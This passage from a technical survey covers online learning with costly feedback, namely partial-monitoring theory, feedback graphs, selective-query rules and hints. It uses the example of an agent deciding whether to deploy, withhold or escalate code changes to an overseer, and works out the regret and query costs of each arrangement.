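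An algorithm built for the worst case keeps buying observations at a steady rate, even if outcomes are random and one action has long been clearly the best. Tsuchiya and Ito (2024), in *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning*, gave the first algorithm for paid observations that handles both the worst case and random outcomes without needing to be told which applies. In every round it balances three sources of regret: noise in its loss estimates, the price of reducing that noise, and slow adaptation. As its choices concentrate on one action, noise in the estimates adds less regret, so it buys fewer observations. If the evidence shifts and its choices spread out again, it buys more.

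Against an adversary the algorithm has the same rate as that of Seldin and colleagues. When outcomes are random and the best action beats every other by at least Δ on average, its total regret is at most of order

max(c, 1) × N ln N × ln T / Δ².

This rate has Δ² in the denominator, whereas the rate for an ordinary bandit problem has Δ. In both cases the learner needs about ln T / Δ² observations of a rival action to be confident that it is worse. An ordinary bandit learner gets each observation by taking the worse action, which adds Δ to its regret and so cancels one factor of Δ. When the learner pays for queries, each observation instead adds the price c, however close the two actions are, so the Δ² remains.

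The rate for random outcomes grows with ln T and the worst-case rate grows with T^(2/3), so the first is eventually much smaller, but this can take many rounds. With a hundred actions, c = 1 and Δ = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the rate over a million rounds is about 640,000 for random outcomes and 79,000 for the worst case, so the worst-case guarantee is the useful one at that scale. Over a billion rounds, the rates are about 950,000 for random outcomes and 7.8 million for the worst case.

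The best action usually depends on the case. Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini (2025), in *Linear contextual bandits with paid observations*, let the learner see d features of each case before it acts, and assume that each action's average loss is a linear function of them. An adversary may choose these functions in advance, but the cases arrive at random. In the simplest example, there are d unrelated kinds of case, all equally frequent. Each kind is then a separate game with T/d rounds, and adding the lower bounds for the d games gives (cNd)^(1/3)T^(2/3). Both of their algorithms reach this rate up to logarithmic factors, so the worst case is largely settled.

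The upper and lower bounds don't yet match when outcomes are random. The cost of observations must then be at least of order cNd ln T / Δ². One of the two algorithms has the right dependence on T, but its guarantee also contains a factor of 1/p², where p is the probability of the rarest kind of case. This factor is 36 with six equally common kinds, and 10,000 if one kind makes up only 1% of cases. The other algorithm's guarantee avoids this factor but grows with (ln T)², which is about 190 for a million rounds. Baudry and colleagues leave open whether one algorithm can avoid both, and whether their lower bounds are tight at every price. Their guarantees also require the learner to know exactly how often each kind of case occurs, which a firm could only estimate from its records.

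## Testing whether an oversight arrangement reveals enough to learn from

When a firm buys verdicts one at a time, each verdict reveals the outcome, so the firm only has to decide how many to buy. In many other oversight arrangements, what can be learned depends less conveniently on the action taken. When an agent hands a decision to a person, the person makes the decision and also shows what the right one was. A firm that investigates the payments it blocks may never check the ones it allows. *Partial monitoring* is the general theory of such repeated decisions. Its main theorem gives the rate at which minimax regret grows with the horizon T, based only on what the learner observes and loses for each combination of action and outcome.

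### Describing an arrangement with two tables

The description lists the learner's actions and the possible outcomes. A *loss table* gives the loss of each action under each outcome, and a *signal table* gives what the learner sees. The learner knows both tables from the start, but during play it sees only signals, not the outcome or its own loss. Regret compares the learner with the best single action, such as "always deploy", instead of the best of N candidate policies.

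Suppose a coding agent proposes changes to a live system, and each change is either safe or harmful. The learner can deploy a change, withhold it, or escalate it to a reliable overseer. The learner loses 1 if it deploys a harmful change or withholds a safe one. It loses c whenever it escalates, which covers the overseer's time and the delay.

| Action | Loss if safe | Loss if harmful | Signal if safe | Signal if harmful |
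|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 0 | 1 | nothing | nothing |
| Withhold | 1 | 0 | nothing | nothing |
| Escalate | c | c | "safe" | "harmful" |

*Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) uses the same game to describe a spam filter that may answer "don't know". Setting c = 1 gives the game in which looking incurs the same loss as a mistake.

All that matters about the signals is which outcomes produce the same one. A *signal matrix* records this for one action. It has a row for each distinct signal and a column for each outcome, with a 1 where that outcome produces that signal and a 0 elsewhere. Deploy and withhold each have the single row (1 1), because both outcomes look alike. Escalate has the rows (1 0) and (0 1). Multiplying an action's signal matrix by the probabilities of the outcomes gives the probabilities of its signals. For deploy and withhold the result is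 always 1, whatever the share of harmful changes, so a learner that only deploys and withholds can never learn that share.

### Finding where each action is best

Let p be the share of changes that are harmful. Deploying loses p per change on average, withholding loses 1 − p, and escalating loses c. With c = 0.2, deploying is best when p is at most 0.2, escalating when p is between 0.2 and 0.8, and withholding when p is at least 0.8. An action's *cell* is the set of outcome mixes for which it is best.

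Two actions are *neighbours* if their cells share a border. With two outcomes, the possible mixes form a line, so a border is a single point. At c = 0.2, the deploy and escalate cells meet at p = 0.2 and the escalate and withhold cells meet at p = 0.8, so deploy and withhold aren't neighbours. With three outcomes, the mixes fill a triangle and a border is a line segment, so actions whose cells touch only at a corner aren't neighbours. With M outcomes, cells must have dimension M − 1 and borders must have dimension M − 2.

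As c rises, the cell for escalation shrinks, until at c = 0.5 it is the single point p = 0.5. Above c = 0.5, escalation is never best, and deploy and withhold are neighbours, meaning their cells share a border. Near a border, two actions are almost equally good, so the learner needs the most evidence to choose between them.

### Global and local observability

A learner can choose well without knowing how much each action loses, as long as it can estimate the *difference* in loss between neighbours. A game is *globally observable* if, for every pair of neighbours a and b, there are numbers v(k, s), one for each action k and signal s, such that under every outcome i

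Σₖ v(k, signal of k under i) = loss of a under i − loss of b under i.

The sum runs over all actions. Equivalently, the loss difference must be a weighted sum of the rows of the signal matrices. Given the numbers v(k, s), the learner can estimate the loss difference by picking actions at random. After taking action k and seeing signal s, it divides v(k, s) by the probability of picking k, so that the estimate equals the loss difference on average. The random-query algorithm divides losses by q for the same reason.

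Global observability allows the learner to use any action for information, however large its loss. A game is *locally observable* if the numbers can be zero for every action outside the *neighbourhood* of a and b, which consists of a, b and any other action that is also best wherever a and b tie for best.

For c = 0.2, deploy's loss minus escalate's is −0.2 if the change is safe and 0.8 if it is harmful. Assigning −0.2 to the signal "safe", 0.8 to the signal "harmful" and zero to everything else recovers this difference. The non-zero numbers all belong to escalate, which is one of the two neighbours. The same works for withhold and escalate with the two numbers exchanged, so the game is locally observable.

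For c = 0.7, the only neighbours are deploy and withhold, and their loss difference is −1 if the change is safe and 1 if it is harmful. Each has only one signal, so each contributes the same number to the sum under both outcomes, and the sum cannot be −1 in one case and 1 in the other. Escalate's signals could produce both values, but escalate is outside the neighbourhood because it loses 0.7 at p = 0.5, where deploy and withhold tie with a loss of 0.5. The game is therefore globally observable but not locally observable.

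When c = 0.5, all three actions lose 0.5 at the point where deploy and withhold tie. Escalate is therefore in their neighbourhood, and the game is locally observable.

*Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (Antos, Bartók and colleagues, 2011) gives a shortcut for games with only two outcomes. Actions that are never best are dropped, and the rest are ordered by their loss under one of the outcomes. If two consecutive actions are both uninformative, the game isn't locally observable. For c = 0.2, the order is deploy, escalate, withhold, so the informative action, escalate, sits between the two uninformative ones. For c = 0.7, only deploy and withhold are left, so the game isn't locally observable.

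With more outcomes, a game can fail the local test even if every action is sometimes the best one. *Partial monitoring* (Bartók, Foster and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a seller who names a price and sees only whether the buyer accepts. Suppose the buyer's limit is $1, $2 or $3. A price of $1 always sells, and a price of $3 sells only if the limit is $3, so the seller can't use either price to distinguish a limit of $1 from one of $2. The seller needs that information to compare the two prices and can get it only by asking $2, which is usually not the best price when $1 and $3 are tied.

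### The classification theorem

Every game with finitely many actions and outcomes falls into one of four classes:

- If a single action is best for every mix of outcomes, the minimax regret is zero.
- If there are neighbours and the game is locally observable, it is of order √T.
- If the game is globally but not locally observable, it is of order T^(2/3).
- Otherwise it grows in proportion to T.

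No finite game has a minimax regret of order T^0.6, for example. Researchers call the classes trivial, easy, hard and hopeless.

The theorem determines how minimax regret grows with T in the example for every c. If escalation is free (c = 0), the learner can always escalate and has no regret. The minimax regret is of order √T for 0 < c ≤ 0.5 and of order T^(2/3) for c > 0.5.

If the overseer approves everything, whatever the outcome, Escalate's signal matrix is (1 1) like the others, so the game isn't globally observable and regret is linear for any c above 0. The learner sees the same signals in a run where every change is safe as in one where every change is harmful, so it behaves the same way in both. Each escalation adds c to its regret in both runs, and each deployment or withholding adds 1 in one of them. The two regrets therefore add up to at least the smaller of T and 2cT. With c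 = 0.2 and a million changes, the regret is at least 200,000 in one of the runs. The same problem arises if an overseer recognises most harmful changes but can't tell one kind from a safe change.

### Taking over a decision or commenting on it

When a firm instead pays c for a verdict on an action the agent has already taken, the learner has four actions: deploy, withhold, deploy with a check, and withhold with a check. (Some losses exceed 1, but dividing the whole table by 1 + c fixes this without changing the class.)

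Adding a check to either deploying or withholding increases the loss by exactly c, so a checked action is never best. This leaves deploying and withholding without a check as the only neighbours, and neither produces a signal. At the point where these two tie, both checked versions still lose c more. The game is therefore globally but not locally observable for every positive c, which explains the T^(2/3) rate for priced queries.

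If a review costs $100 and the worst mistake costs $500, c is 0.2 in both arrangements, but regret is of order √T if the reviewer takes over the decision and T^(2/3) if the reviewer only comments on it afterwards. Escalation can prevent a mistake as well as provide information, so for some shares of harmful changes it is worth the $100 even if the learner has nothing left to learn. A review after the decision can recover its cost only by improving later decisions.

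The jump at c = 0.5 is in the growth rate of regret, so it matters most for systems that make a very large number of decisions. At a fixed horizon, regret changes gradually with c, because raising c by 0.001 can change a learner's regret by at most 0.001 × T. When p is 0.5, the expected loss from escalating is c − 0.5 higher than from deploying or withholding. This difference plays the same role as the loss from a separate query in the earlier two-world calculation, which therefore gives a lower bound on regret of 0.47 (c − 0.5)^(1/3) T^(2/3). Over a million changes, this bound is about 1,020 for c = 0.51, 2,190 for c = 0.6 and 3,750 for c = 1.

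### Low regret with many queries

The theorem doesn't limit the number of queries. Suppose that c = 0.2 and that a random 40% of changes are harmful. Escalating a change loses 0.2, while deploying it loses 0.4 on average and withholding it loses 0.6, so every change the learner doesn't escalate adds at least 0.2 to its expected regret. To keep that regret within 10,000 over a million changes, the learner can decide at most 50,000 itself and must escalate at least 950,000. At ten minutes each, the escalations would take about 158,000 hours.

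If only 5% of changes are harmful, deploying is best and each escalation adds 0.15 to the regret. A learner with the same regret then escalates at most about 67,000 changes. So a manager who reads that an arrangement allows regret of order √T still has to work out which action is likely to be best. If escalation is best, the learner will escalate almost every change, and a firm without enough reviewers can't follow the strategy.

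### Feedback from only one of two decisions

Sometimes the agent has no separate way to ask for feedback, but one of its ordinary decisions provides it. The standard example is *apple tasting*. An orchard must decide whether to sell or taste each apple. It loses 1 if it sells a rotten apple and 1 if it tastes a healthy one, which it can then no longer sell. Only tasting reveals whether the apple was rotten. A firm is in the same position if it investigates every payment it blocks but never hears about the ones it approves.

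Selling and tasting are neighbours, and tasting alone provides enough information to estimate their loss difference. The game is therefore locally observable and, as Antos and colleagues showed, its regret is of order √T. The same is true when the other decision is the informative one, as when a firm hears from customers about the frauds it approved but never learns whether the payments it blocked were legitimate. One-sided feedback adds little regret here because the informative decision could plausibly be the best one.

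*Efficient Contextual Partial Monitoring with General Function Approximation* (Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) treats routing prompts between two language models as an apple tasting game. A cheap model drafts an answer, and the system either serves it or pays for a stronger model's answer, which the paper assumes is correct. The system learns whether the draft was right only if it pays. If c is the price of the stronger model divided by the loss from serving a wrong answer, this is the deploy–withhold–escalate game without the option to withhold.

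Without the option to withhold, the game is locally observable for every c between 0 and 1. At c = 0.7, removing it therefore lowers the growth rate of regret from T^(2/3) to √T. Regret falls because it is no longer measured against a policy of withholding, not because the learner is better off. If 90% of drafts are wrong, always withholding would lose 0.1 per prompt, while always escalating loses 0.7.

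### Why failing the local test costs T^(2/3)

A rough calculation explains both rates. Suppose two neighbours differ by Δ in average loss. As before, finding out which is better takes about 1/Δ² informative signals, and choosing the worse one for the whole run adds ΔT to the regret.

In a locally observable game, the informative actions are in the neighbourhood, and their expected loss is at most about Δ above that of the best action. Collecting the signals then adds about 1/Δ to the regret in total. The worst Δ for the learner is 1/√T, where 1/Δ equals ΔT, and the regret is then of order √T.

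In a game that isn't locally observable, each use of an informative action adds at least a fixed amount ε to the regret, however small Δ is. This has the same effect as adding a loss of ε for each query, so regret is of order ε^(1/3)T^(2/3).

The proof of the lower bound makes this precise. Lattimore and Szepesvári's version has four steps.

1. Take two neighbours a and b that fail the local test, and a mix of outcomes u in the middle of their border. At u both are best, and every action outside their neighbourhood loses at least ε more.

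2. Find a direction v in which the outcome probabilities can shift without affecting the signals of any action in the neighbourhood, although the loss difference between a and b does change. Such a direction always exists. If the game fails the local test, the loss difference isn't a weighted sum of the rows of the neighbourhood's signal matrices. Some part of it is therefore perpendicular to all those rows, and this part is the direction v. Scale it so that a step of length Δ changes the loss difference by Δ.

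3. Set up two worlds with outcome probabilities u − Δv and u + Δv. Action a is better by Δ in one of them, and b is better by Δ in the other.

4. Count the evidence. Actions in the neighbourhood produce the same signals with the same probabilities in both worlds, so they add no relative entropy. Any other action adds at most CΔ², where C depends on the game. If the learner takes such costly actions K times on average in the first world, its regrets in the two worlds add up to at least

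εK/2 + (ΔT/8) e^(−CΔ²K).

If K is above T^(2/3), the first term alone is of order T^(2/3). If K is smaller, choosing Δ proportional to T^(−1/3) keeps the exponent bounded and makes the second term of order T^(2/3).

In the example with c = 0.7, u is an even mix of safe and harmful changes, and v moves probability from safe to harmful. The two worlds are the nearly fair coins from the earlier lower bounds, with ε = 0.2. In a hopeless game, no action can detect v, so the learner cannot get evidence about which world it is in. Δ can then stay fixed however long the game lasts, so regret grows linearly.

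In their proof, Bartók and colleagues chose v so that only the signals of a and b stay the same. They overlooked other actions in the neighbourhood, which might reveal v with almost no extra loss. In the example with c = 0.5, escalating distinguishes the two worlds, which deploying and withholding cannot do, and its expected loss is no higher than theirs when p is 0.5. Lattimore and Szepesvári corrected the error by including the signals of the whole neighbourhood.

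### How researchers completed the theorem

Piccolboni and Schindelhauer proved in 2001 that every finite game either has linear minimax regret or allows regret of about T^(3/4). In 2006 Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz showed that Piccolboni and Schindelhauer's algorithm achieves T^(2/3) in the second case, and also proved the lower bound for c = 1. They knew that many other games allow √T regret, but did not determine which ones.

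Antos and colleagues answered the question for games with two outcomes, and Bartók and colleagues answered it for any finite number. Their classification covers every game when outcomes are random draws from one fixed distribution. When an adversary chooses the outcomes, it leaves out games in which two actions have identical losses and *degenerate* games, which contain actions that are sometimes tied for best but never the only best choice. Escalation at c = 0.5 is a degenerate action. Such actions can be very informative, and existing algorithms didn't use them often enough.

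Lattimore and Szepesvári closed this gap in 2018. Their algorithm moves a little probability from two neighbours to the degenerate actions between them, in proportions that leave the expected loss unchanged. They also found that earlier analyses had exchanged an expectation and a maximum, and designed their algorithm to avoid this problem. Their upper bound for locally observable games still had a logarithmic factor, which they removed in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (2019). The growth rate of regret in T is now known exactly for all finite games with sublinear regret.

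A hard game is much easier if outcomes are random and their distribution stays a fixed distance away from the borders that fail the local test. The algorithm of Bartók and colleagues then has regret of order √T, up to a logarithmic factor, even if it isn't told in advance that this condition holds. With c = 0.7, the distribution stays far enough away if the share of harmful changes is never close to one half.

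### What the constants hide

Two games in the same class can have very different regret, because the theorem leaves out constant factors. These factors depend on the tables and are not well understood.

Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019), in *Exploration by Optimisation in Partial Monitoring*, give one algorithm with explicit guarantees for both the easy and the hard class. For a locally observable game with k actions, no degenerate or duplicate actions and at most s different signals per action, its regret is at most

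2k^(3/2) s √(3T ln k).

In the example with c = 0.2, where k = 3 and s = 2, the regret guarantee over a million changes is about 37,700. With c = 0.7, the guarantee for globally observable games is about 40,600, which is nearly the same. Over a billion changes, the guarantees are 1.2 million and 4.1 million, because the second grows faster with the number of changes.

An algorithm designed for a particular game can do better. For example, the random-query algorithm guarantees about 21,100 over a million changes for any c between 0.5 and 1. The two-world argument at the border p = 0.2 gives a lower bound of only about 50 for c = 0.2. A firm therefore can't determine its budget from the class alone.

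The paper also explains how a good algorithm behaves in the example, using c = 0.25. Suppose a standard weighting algorithm would deploy with probability 0.5, withhold with probability 0.2 and escalate with probability 0.3. Deploying and withholding with equal probability loses 0.5 on average whatever the outcome, while escalating loses only 0.25. The learner can therefore move 0.2 of probability from each of the first two actions to escalating, so that it deploys with probability 0.3 and escalates with probability 0.7. This lowers its expected loss by 0.1 under either outcome and gives it more than twice as much information. A learner that is unsure whether to deploy or withhold should escalate if c is below 0.5.

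The constants can become very large when there are many outcomes. They depend on how large the numbers v(k, s) must be, because larger numbers make the estimates noisier. Lattimore and Szepesvári's general bound on their size is √d (1 + k)^(d/2) for k actions and d outcomes. With three actions, this is about 6 for two outcomes and about 3,200 for ten. They believe that exponential growth is unavoidable in general, but the known lower bounds are far smaller. They also leave open whether the size of these numbers determines the regret.

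### From tables to linear models

The two tables quickly become too large to use. If each of a hundred actions can turn out right or wrong independently of the others, there are 2^100 possible outcomes, and the tables need a column for each. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making* (Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause, 2023) replaces the tables with linear functions. An unknown list of d numbers describes the world, and in this example d is a hundred. Each action has a known set of weights that turns these numbers into its reward, and another that turns them into what the learner observes, plus noise.

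The same four classes exist in this model, with similar tests. A single method, *information-directed sampling*, achieves close to the best possible rate in all of them. In each round it chooses the probabilities of its actions to minimise the squared estimated regret divided by the expected information, so it can take an action that looks bad if that action is informative enough.

Kirschner and colleagues also point out that the class depends on which worlds are possible. In the example with c = 0.7, if the firm knows for certain that at most 40% of changes are harmful, deploying is always best in expectation and the learner needs no feedback. But if that assumption fails and the share rises to 60%, a learner without feedback will never notice.

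In their model the world stays fixed and only the noise varies. Di Gennaro, Eldowa and Cesa-Bianchi (2025), in *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring*, let an adversary change the world in every round and obtain the same rates of √T and T^(2/3). The constants in their bounds are easier to interpret because they measure how well the observations align with the losses. In one example, the learner observes a weighted average of two quantities: the average loss of all actions, with weight 1 − ε, and the loss of the action it took, with weight ε. The game is locally observable for every positive ε, but to recover the difference between two actions' losses, the learner has to divide the difference between their observations by ε, which means multiplying by 100 if ε is 0.01. An overseer whose scores mostly reflect how the whole system is doing would create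 this kind of problem, although the arrangement formally passes the test.

The division into four classes depends on the game having finitely many outcomes or a linear structure like this one. Di Gennaro and colleagues cite Lattimore's result that games with infinitely many outcomes can have minimax regret of about T^x for any x between 1/2 and 1.

### Feedback graphs

A simpler description is enough when each action reveals the exact losses of certain actions and nothing else. In *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs*, Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2015) draw an arrow from each action to every action whose loss it reveals, including itself if it reveals its own. Regret is of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors, if every action either reveals its own loss or has its loss revealed by all the others. If some action meets neither condition but every action has at least one incoming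 arrow, regret is of order T^(2/3). If some action has no incoming arrow, regret is linear.

Removing just two arrows from the full-feedback graph raises the regret rate from √T to T^(2/3) if one is an action's arrow to itself and the other points to that action from a different action.

A graph leaves out what the learner knows about the losses, so the regret rate derived from it can be too pessimistic. In the deploy–withhold–escalate game, escalating reveals all three losses and the other actions reveal none. The rate based on the graph alone is T^(2/3) for every c, because the graph allows any combination of losses. The loss table also shows that escalating always has loss c and that exactly one of the other two actions is wrong. With this information, the rate falls to √T when c is at most 0.5.

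### Deciding case by case

In *contextual* partial monitoring, the learner sees some information about each case, such as which files a change touches, before it acts. The outcome probabilities depend on this context in an unknown way, and the benchmark is the best action for each context instead of one action for the whole run.

This can greatly reduce the number of escalations. Suppose 90% of changes are routine and 1% of these are harmful, while half of the remaining 10% are harmful. With c = 0.2, the best single action is to deploy everything, which loses 0.059 per change. Deploying the routine changes and escalating the rest loses 0.029 per change, and only one change in ten needs review.

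The loss and signal tables also determine the growth rate when the learner sees contexts. Balagopalan and colleagues explain that earlier work achieved √T and T^(2/3) regret in this setting, but its algorithm had to solve an optimisation problem with no known efficient solution in every round. They replace this step with simple rules. A prediction model estimates the outcome probabilities from past contexts, actions and signals. In a globally observable game, the learner usually takes the action that looks best and explores at random with a small probability. In a locally observable game, it gives each action a probability that falls as its estimated disadvantage grows, so it explores most when the actions look about equally good.

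In tests on the routing problem, the second rule did better than earlier methods. The learner used features of the prompt and the weak model's uncertainty and internal state to decide whether to call the strong model. The guarantees assume that outcomes are random given the context, and that the prediction model can represent the true relationship between contexts and outcomes. An attacker who learns to make harmful changes look routine would violate the first assumption, because the meaning of a context would change during the run.

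## When fewer queries are enough

The worst-case lower bounds assume that candidate policies disagree about every action and that outcomes are close to fair coin flips. Real approval rules agree on most payments, and some are plainly better than others. Overseers can also give more useful answers, for example by deciding a case before the agent does. All of this can reduce the number of queries needed, but a firm that relies on such a reduction needs a way to notice when the assumption behind it is false.

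### Asking when the candidates disagree

If all hundred policies would approve a payment, the overseer's verdict can't tell them apart, and the learner has no regret in that round whatever the verdict is. Castro and colleagues turned this observation into a query rule. Let A be the share of the total weight on policies that would hold the action back. The learner holds it back with probability A, and queries the overseer with probability

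min(4A(1 − A) + η/3, 1),

where η is the step size. It always asks when the weight is evenly split, asks 36% of the time when the split is 90 to 10, and asks 4% of the time when it is 99 to 1. After a query it updates the weights as the random-query algorithm does, dividing each loss by the probability of that query.

The rule specifies how rarely a learner can ask for feedback without weakening its guarantee. The reasoning is simplest when one of the N policies is never wrong. The learner then follows the majority vote of the policies it hasn't ruled out. If it sees every outcome, it makes at most log₂ N mistakes, because each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining policies.

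Now suppose the learner asks only with probability q when a minority share s of the remaining policies disagrees with the rest. If the minority is right, the learner makes one mistake. With probability q it also finds out and discards the majority, which lowers the base-2 logarithm of the number of remaining policies by log₂(1/s). The old bound still holds if the expected reduction is at least 1, so q = 1/log₂(1/s) is enough. This probability is 1 for an even split and 0.15 when one policy in a hundred disagrees. With a hundred policies, the learner still makes at most 6.6 mistakes on average.

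When no policy is perfect, the same method gives a probability that has no simple formula but is at most 4A(1 − A) + η/3. The number of queries depends on how helpful the data are, but for every sequence of outcomes, the guarantee on expected regret is the same as if the overseer checked everything (1,517 in the running example).

Suppose that in every round, whatever happened before, the best policy's expected loss is lower than every other policy's by at least Δ. The expected number of queries is then at most

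(50 / (ηΔ²)) × ln(N ln T / η) + 3ηT + 1.

After t rounds, the best policy's estimated lead is about Δt. The noise in the estimate can be as large as √(t/η), because the learner sometimes asks with a probability of only η/3. The lead therefore exceeds the noise after about 1/(ηΔ²) rounds. Since η shrinks as 1/√T, this is of order √T/Δ², apart from logarithmic factors. After this early phase, the learner asks at close to its minimum rate. The best policy may do badly at first, as long as its average lead reaches Δ before the early phase ends.

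The constants make the bound almost useless for a million actions. Even with a gap of 0.5, it is 425,000 queries, and for gaps below about 0.32 it exceeds the number of actions. For a billion actions and a gap of 0.5, it is 17 million queries, or 1.7% of the number of actions.

The proof counts every round of the early phase as a query, so the true number is usually lower. In a rough calculation that ignores noise, if every rival is worse than the best policy by 0.05 per action, its relative weight shrinks by a factor of e about every 3,300 actions. After 30,000 actions, the ninety-nine rivals together have about 1% of the weight, and the learner queries only slightly more than one action in 494. The total is at most about 32,000 queries. If the firm used that many queries on randomly chosen actions, its guaranteed regret would be about 8,500 instead of 1,517.

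Castro and colleagues also simulated 50,000 rounds and averaged the results over 500 runs. In each round the learner saw a random number x between 0 and 1 and predicted a label of 0 or 1. Each of the 225 candidate policies predicted 1 when x was at or above a threshold. The thresholds were evenly spaced, and the best one was ½. The labels were noisy, especially near ½. In one version the more likely label had probability ½ + ½|x − ½|, so even the best policy was wrong 37.5% of the time. The learner's regret was slightly higher than that of a learner that saw every label, but it asked for far fewer than 50,000 labels. In a second version the labels became reliable more quickly away from the threshold, and the learner asked for even fewer.

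The theorem can't explain this result, because the best threshold beats its neighbours by only about 0.00001 per round, which makes the bound far larger than the number of rounds. But neighbouring thresholds disagree on only one case in 224, so once the weight was concentrated on thresholds near ½, most cases produced no real disagreement. In the first version, average regret fell roughly as one over the number of labels, which is the best possible rate for a learner that can choose which values of x to ask about. The best rate for a learner that can't choose is one over the number of labels raised to the power 2/3.

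The query rate shows whether the learner is actually saving queries. If no policy does clearly better than the others, the learner keeps asking and may exceed the firm's budget, because the rule doesn't cap the number of queries. A firm with a fixed number of reviewers should watch the rate and return to random queries with a fixed budget if it doesn't fall. If a leading policy later starts making mistakes, the minimum query rate still gives the learner a chance to notice. When the learner had only an η/3 probability of requesting an answer, that answer counts so heavily that one mistake divides the policy's weight by about 20.

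A low query rate doesn't mean the agent is doing well. If all hundred policies approve the same kind of fraud, the learner checks each case with probability only 1 in 494.

### Losses that hardly vary

A learner also needs fewer queries when each policy's loss is about the same in every round, because a few observations are then enough to estimate it. Let Q be the sum, over all policies and rounds, of the squared difference between a policy's loss and its average loss. Mitra and Gopalan guarantee a regret of at most √(2QT ln N / m). For a hundred policies and a million rounds, this improves on the best guarantee for random queries only if Q is below 250,000. When every loss is 0 or 1, that requires the policies to have an average error rate below about 0.25%.

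The stronger bound uses only the variation of the best policy, but it requires far more data than the firm has. The best policy's variation times m/T would have to be at least 269 million, and with a million actions this product can't exceed 250,000.

A firm doesn't need to know Q in advance, because one version of the algorithm adds up the variation it observes and halves its step size whenever the total is too large for the current step size. Mitra and Gopalan also prove a lower bound with the same dependence on Q and m, but smaller than the guarantee by a factor of √N.

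### Answers that arrive before the action

A query can also prevent a mistake if the learner gets the answer before it acts. For example, a content platform can have a reviewer judge a post before publishing it. In *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries*, the learner may ask the overseer for the best action in at most m rounds.

These answers can push regret below zero in a single round, because the benchmark is one fixed policy and the best fixed policy is sometimes wrong. Let D be the best policy's total loss minus the total loss of someone who picks the best candidate afresh in every round. If the firm's candidates include "always approve" and "always hold back", one of them is right every time, so D is the best policy's whole loss of 20,000. When the learner asks in m randomly chosen rounds, its regret is

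(1 − m/T) × (regret without queries) − (m/T) × D.

With 10,000 queries the last term is only 200. The benefit is larger than this suggests, because an adversary can't cause much regret without also making D large. If the learner sees every outcome, the weighting algorithm has a regret of at most (ηD + ln N/η)/(1 − η) without queries. Set η to m/T. The factor 1 − m/T cancels the denominator, the saving from the queries cancels ηD, and what remains is

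T ln N / m.

Because D is at most T, m queries can reduce regret by at most m. Regret without queries is of order √T, so the reduction makes little difference until m is near √T. If the learner sees outcomes only when it queries, its regret is of order T/√m, and a reduction of m reaches that order at m = T^(2/3). For T = 1,000,000 actions, these thresholds are 1,000 and 10,000 queries.

When the learner gets feedback only on queries, its loss estimates are noisier, so it needs a smaller step size of m²/T². The guarantee is then T² ln N/m² if m is the average number of queries, and at most twice that if m is a strict limit. With constants and the hundred policies included, best-action answers improve on the earlier guarantees once the learner makes about 3,000 queries if it sees every outcome, or about 21,000 if it doesn't.

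| Queries | Verdicts after acting | Best action named first, other outcomes unseen | Best action named first, all outcomes seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 48,000 | 48,000 | 1,517 |
| 10,000 | 15,200 | 15,200 | 460 |
| 30,000 | 8,800 | 5,100 | 150 |
| 100,000 | 4,800 | 460 | 46 |

The table shows guaranteed regret over a million actions. Best-action answers help most when the target is strict. To guarantee an average regret of 0.01 without seeing other outcomes, the firm needs about 21,500 best-action answers, only slightly fewer than the 23,000 verdicts it would need after acting. For a target of 0.001, about 67,900 best-action answers are enough. If the firm's actions fall into six kinds, each with its own hidden bias, no algorithm can guarantee that target with fewer than about 94,000 verdicts after acting.

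The lower bounds have the same rates: min(√T, T/m) when the learner sees all outcomes, and min(T/√m, T²/m²) when it sees only those it asks about. In the hard cases, two actions have the same loss in most rounds and differ only in a small share of them. Most queries then don't prevent a mistake, but the learner still has to find out which action is slightly better. The constants in these bounds are so small that the bounds are little help in working out the exact number of queries a firm needs. With 10,000 queries and all outcomes visible, the proved minimum regret is 0.04, while the guaranteed maximum is 460.

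The savings depend on the overseer recognising the best action in advance. An overseer may be able to do this for a harmful post but not for a loan, whose outcome takes years to appear. If the firm eventually sees the losses, it can test the overseer's judgement by counting how often another action would have done better than the one the overseer named.

### Hints, and why a predictable learner wastes them

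An answer can be useful without naming the best action. *Logarithmic Regret from Sublinear Hints* (Bhaskara, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) studies *online linear optimisation*, in which the learner chooses a point in a ball of radius 1 and the environment chooses a cost vector of length at most 1. The loss is the inner product of the two. An agent that adjusts several continuous settings at once could face this problem. Before acting, the learner may ask for a hint, a vector that points at least roughly the same way as the cost vector. It sees the cost vector itself after every round.

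A hint has quality α if its inner product with the cost vector is at least α times the cost vector's squared length. If all cost vectors have length 1, the learner needs at most 20√T/α hints on average, and its expected regret is at most (78 + 38 ln(1 + T))/α. For a million rounds and α = ½, these bounds are 40,000 hints and a regret of about 1,200. Without hints, the same base algorithm guarantees a regret of at most 4,500. If the number of hints grows more slowly than √T/α, regret is again of order √T.

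Few hints are enough because the learner needs them only when the costs mostly cancel out. In that case, the best fixed point gains only about √T in total. The learner can catch up by moving opposite to the hint, which gains at least α each time. If the costs add up in one direction, the learner can follow the best point so far. On a ball, a small change in the total cost moves that point only slightly, so regret grows as ln T without any hints.

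A finite set of policies has no such curved boundary. A tiny change in the losses can make a completely different rule the best one, so the firm can't expect logarithmic regret from √T hints. The lower bound of order T/m for best-action queries applies instead. With m = √T queries, that bound is of order √T.

As with audits, the learner has to choose its queries at random, even if every hint is perfect. Bhaskara and colleagues build a bad sequence for any deterministic learner:

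1. If the learner is about to ask, the cost vector points in one fixed direction. The learner gains 1, but a fixed point can gain from the same direction every time.
2. If it isn't about to ask, the cost vector is at right angles to the learner's point, to that fixed direction and to the sum of all earlier costs. The learner gains nothing, but the sum of the costs keeps growing.

Over T rounds with m hints, the learner gains at most m, while the best fixed point gains √(m² + T − m) by Pythagoras' theorem. The regret is at least the difference between the two, which is about 414 for a million rounds and 1,000 perfect hints. To reduce its regret to order ln T, a deterministic learner needs at least about T/ln T hints, whereas a randomised one needs about √T.

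If B of the hints are bad, the regret bound weakens to order √B ln T/α, provided that whether a hint is bad doesn't depend on whether the learner asks for it. The learner can count the bad hints it has received because it sees the true cost after each round.

### Answers that need correcting

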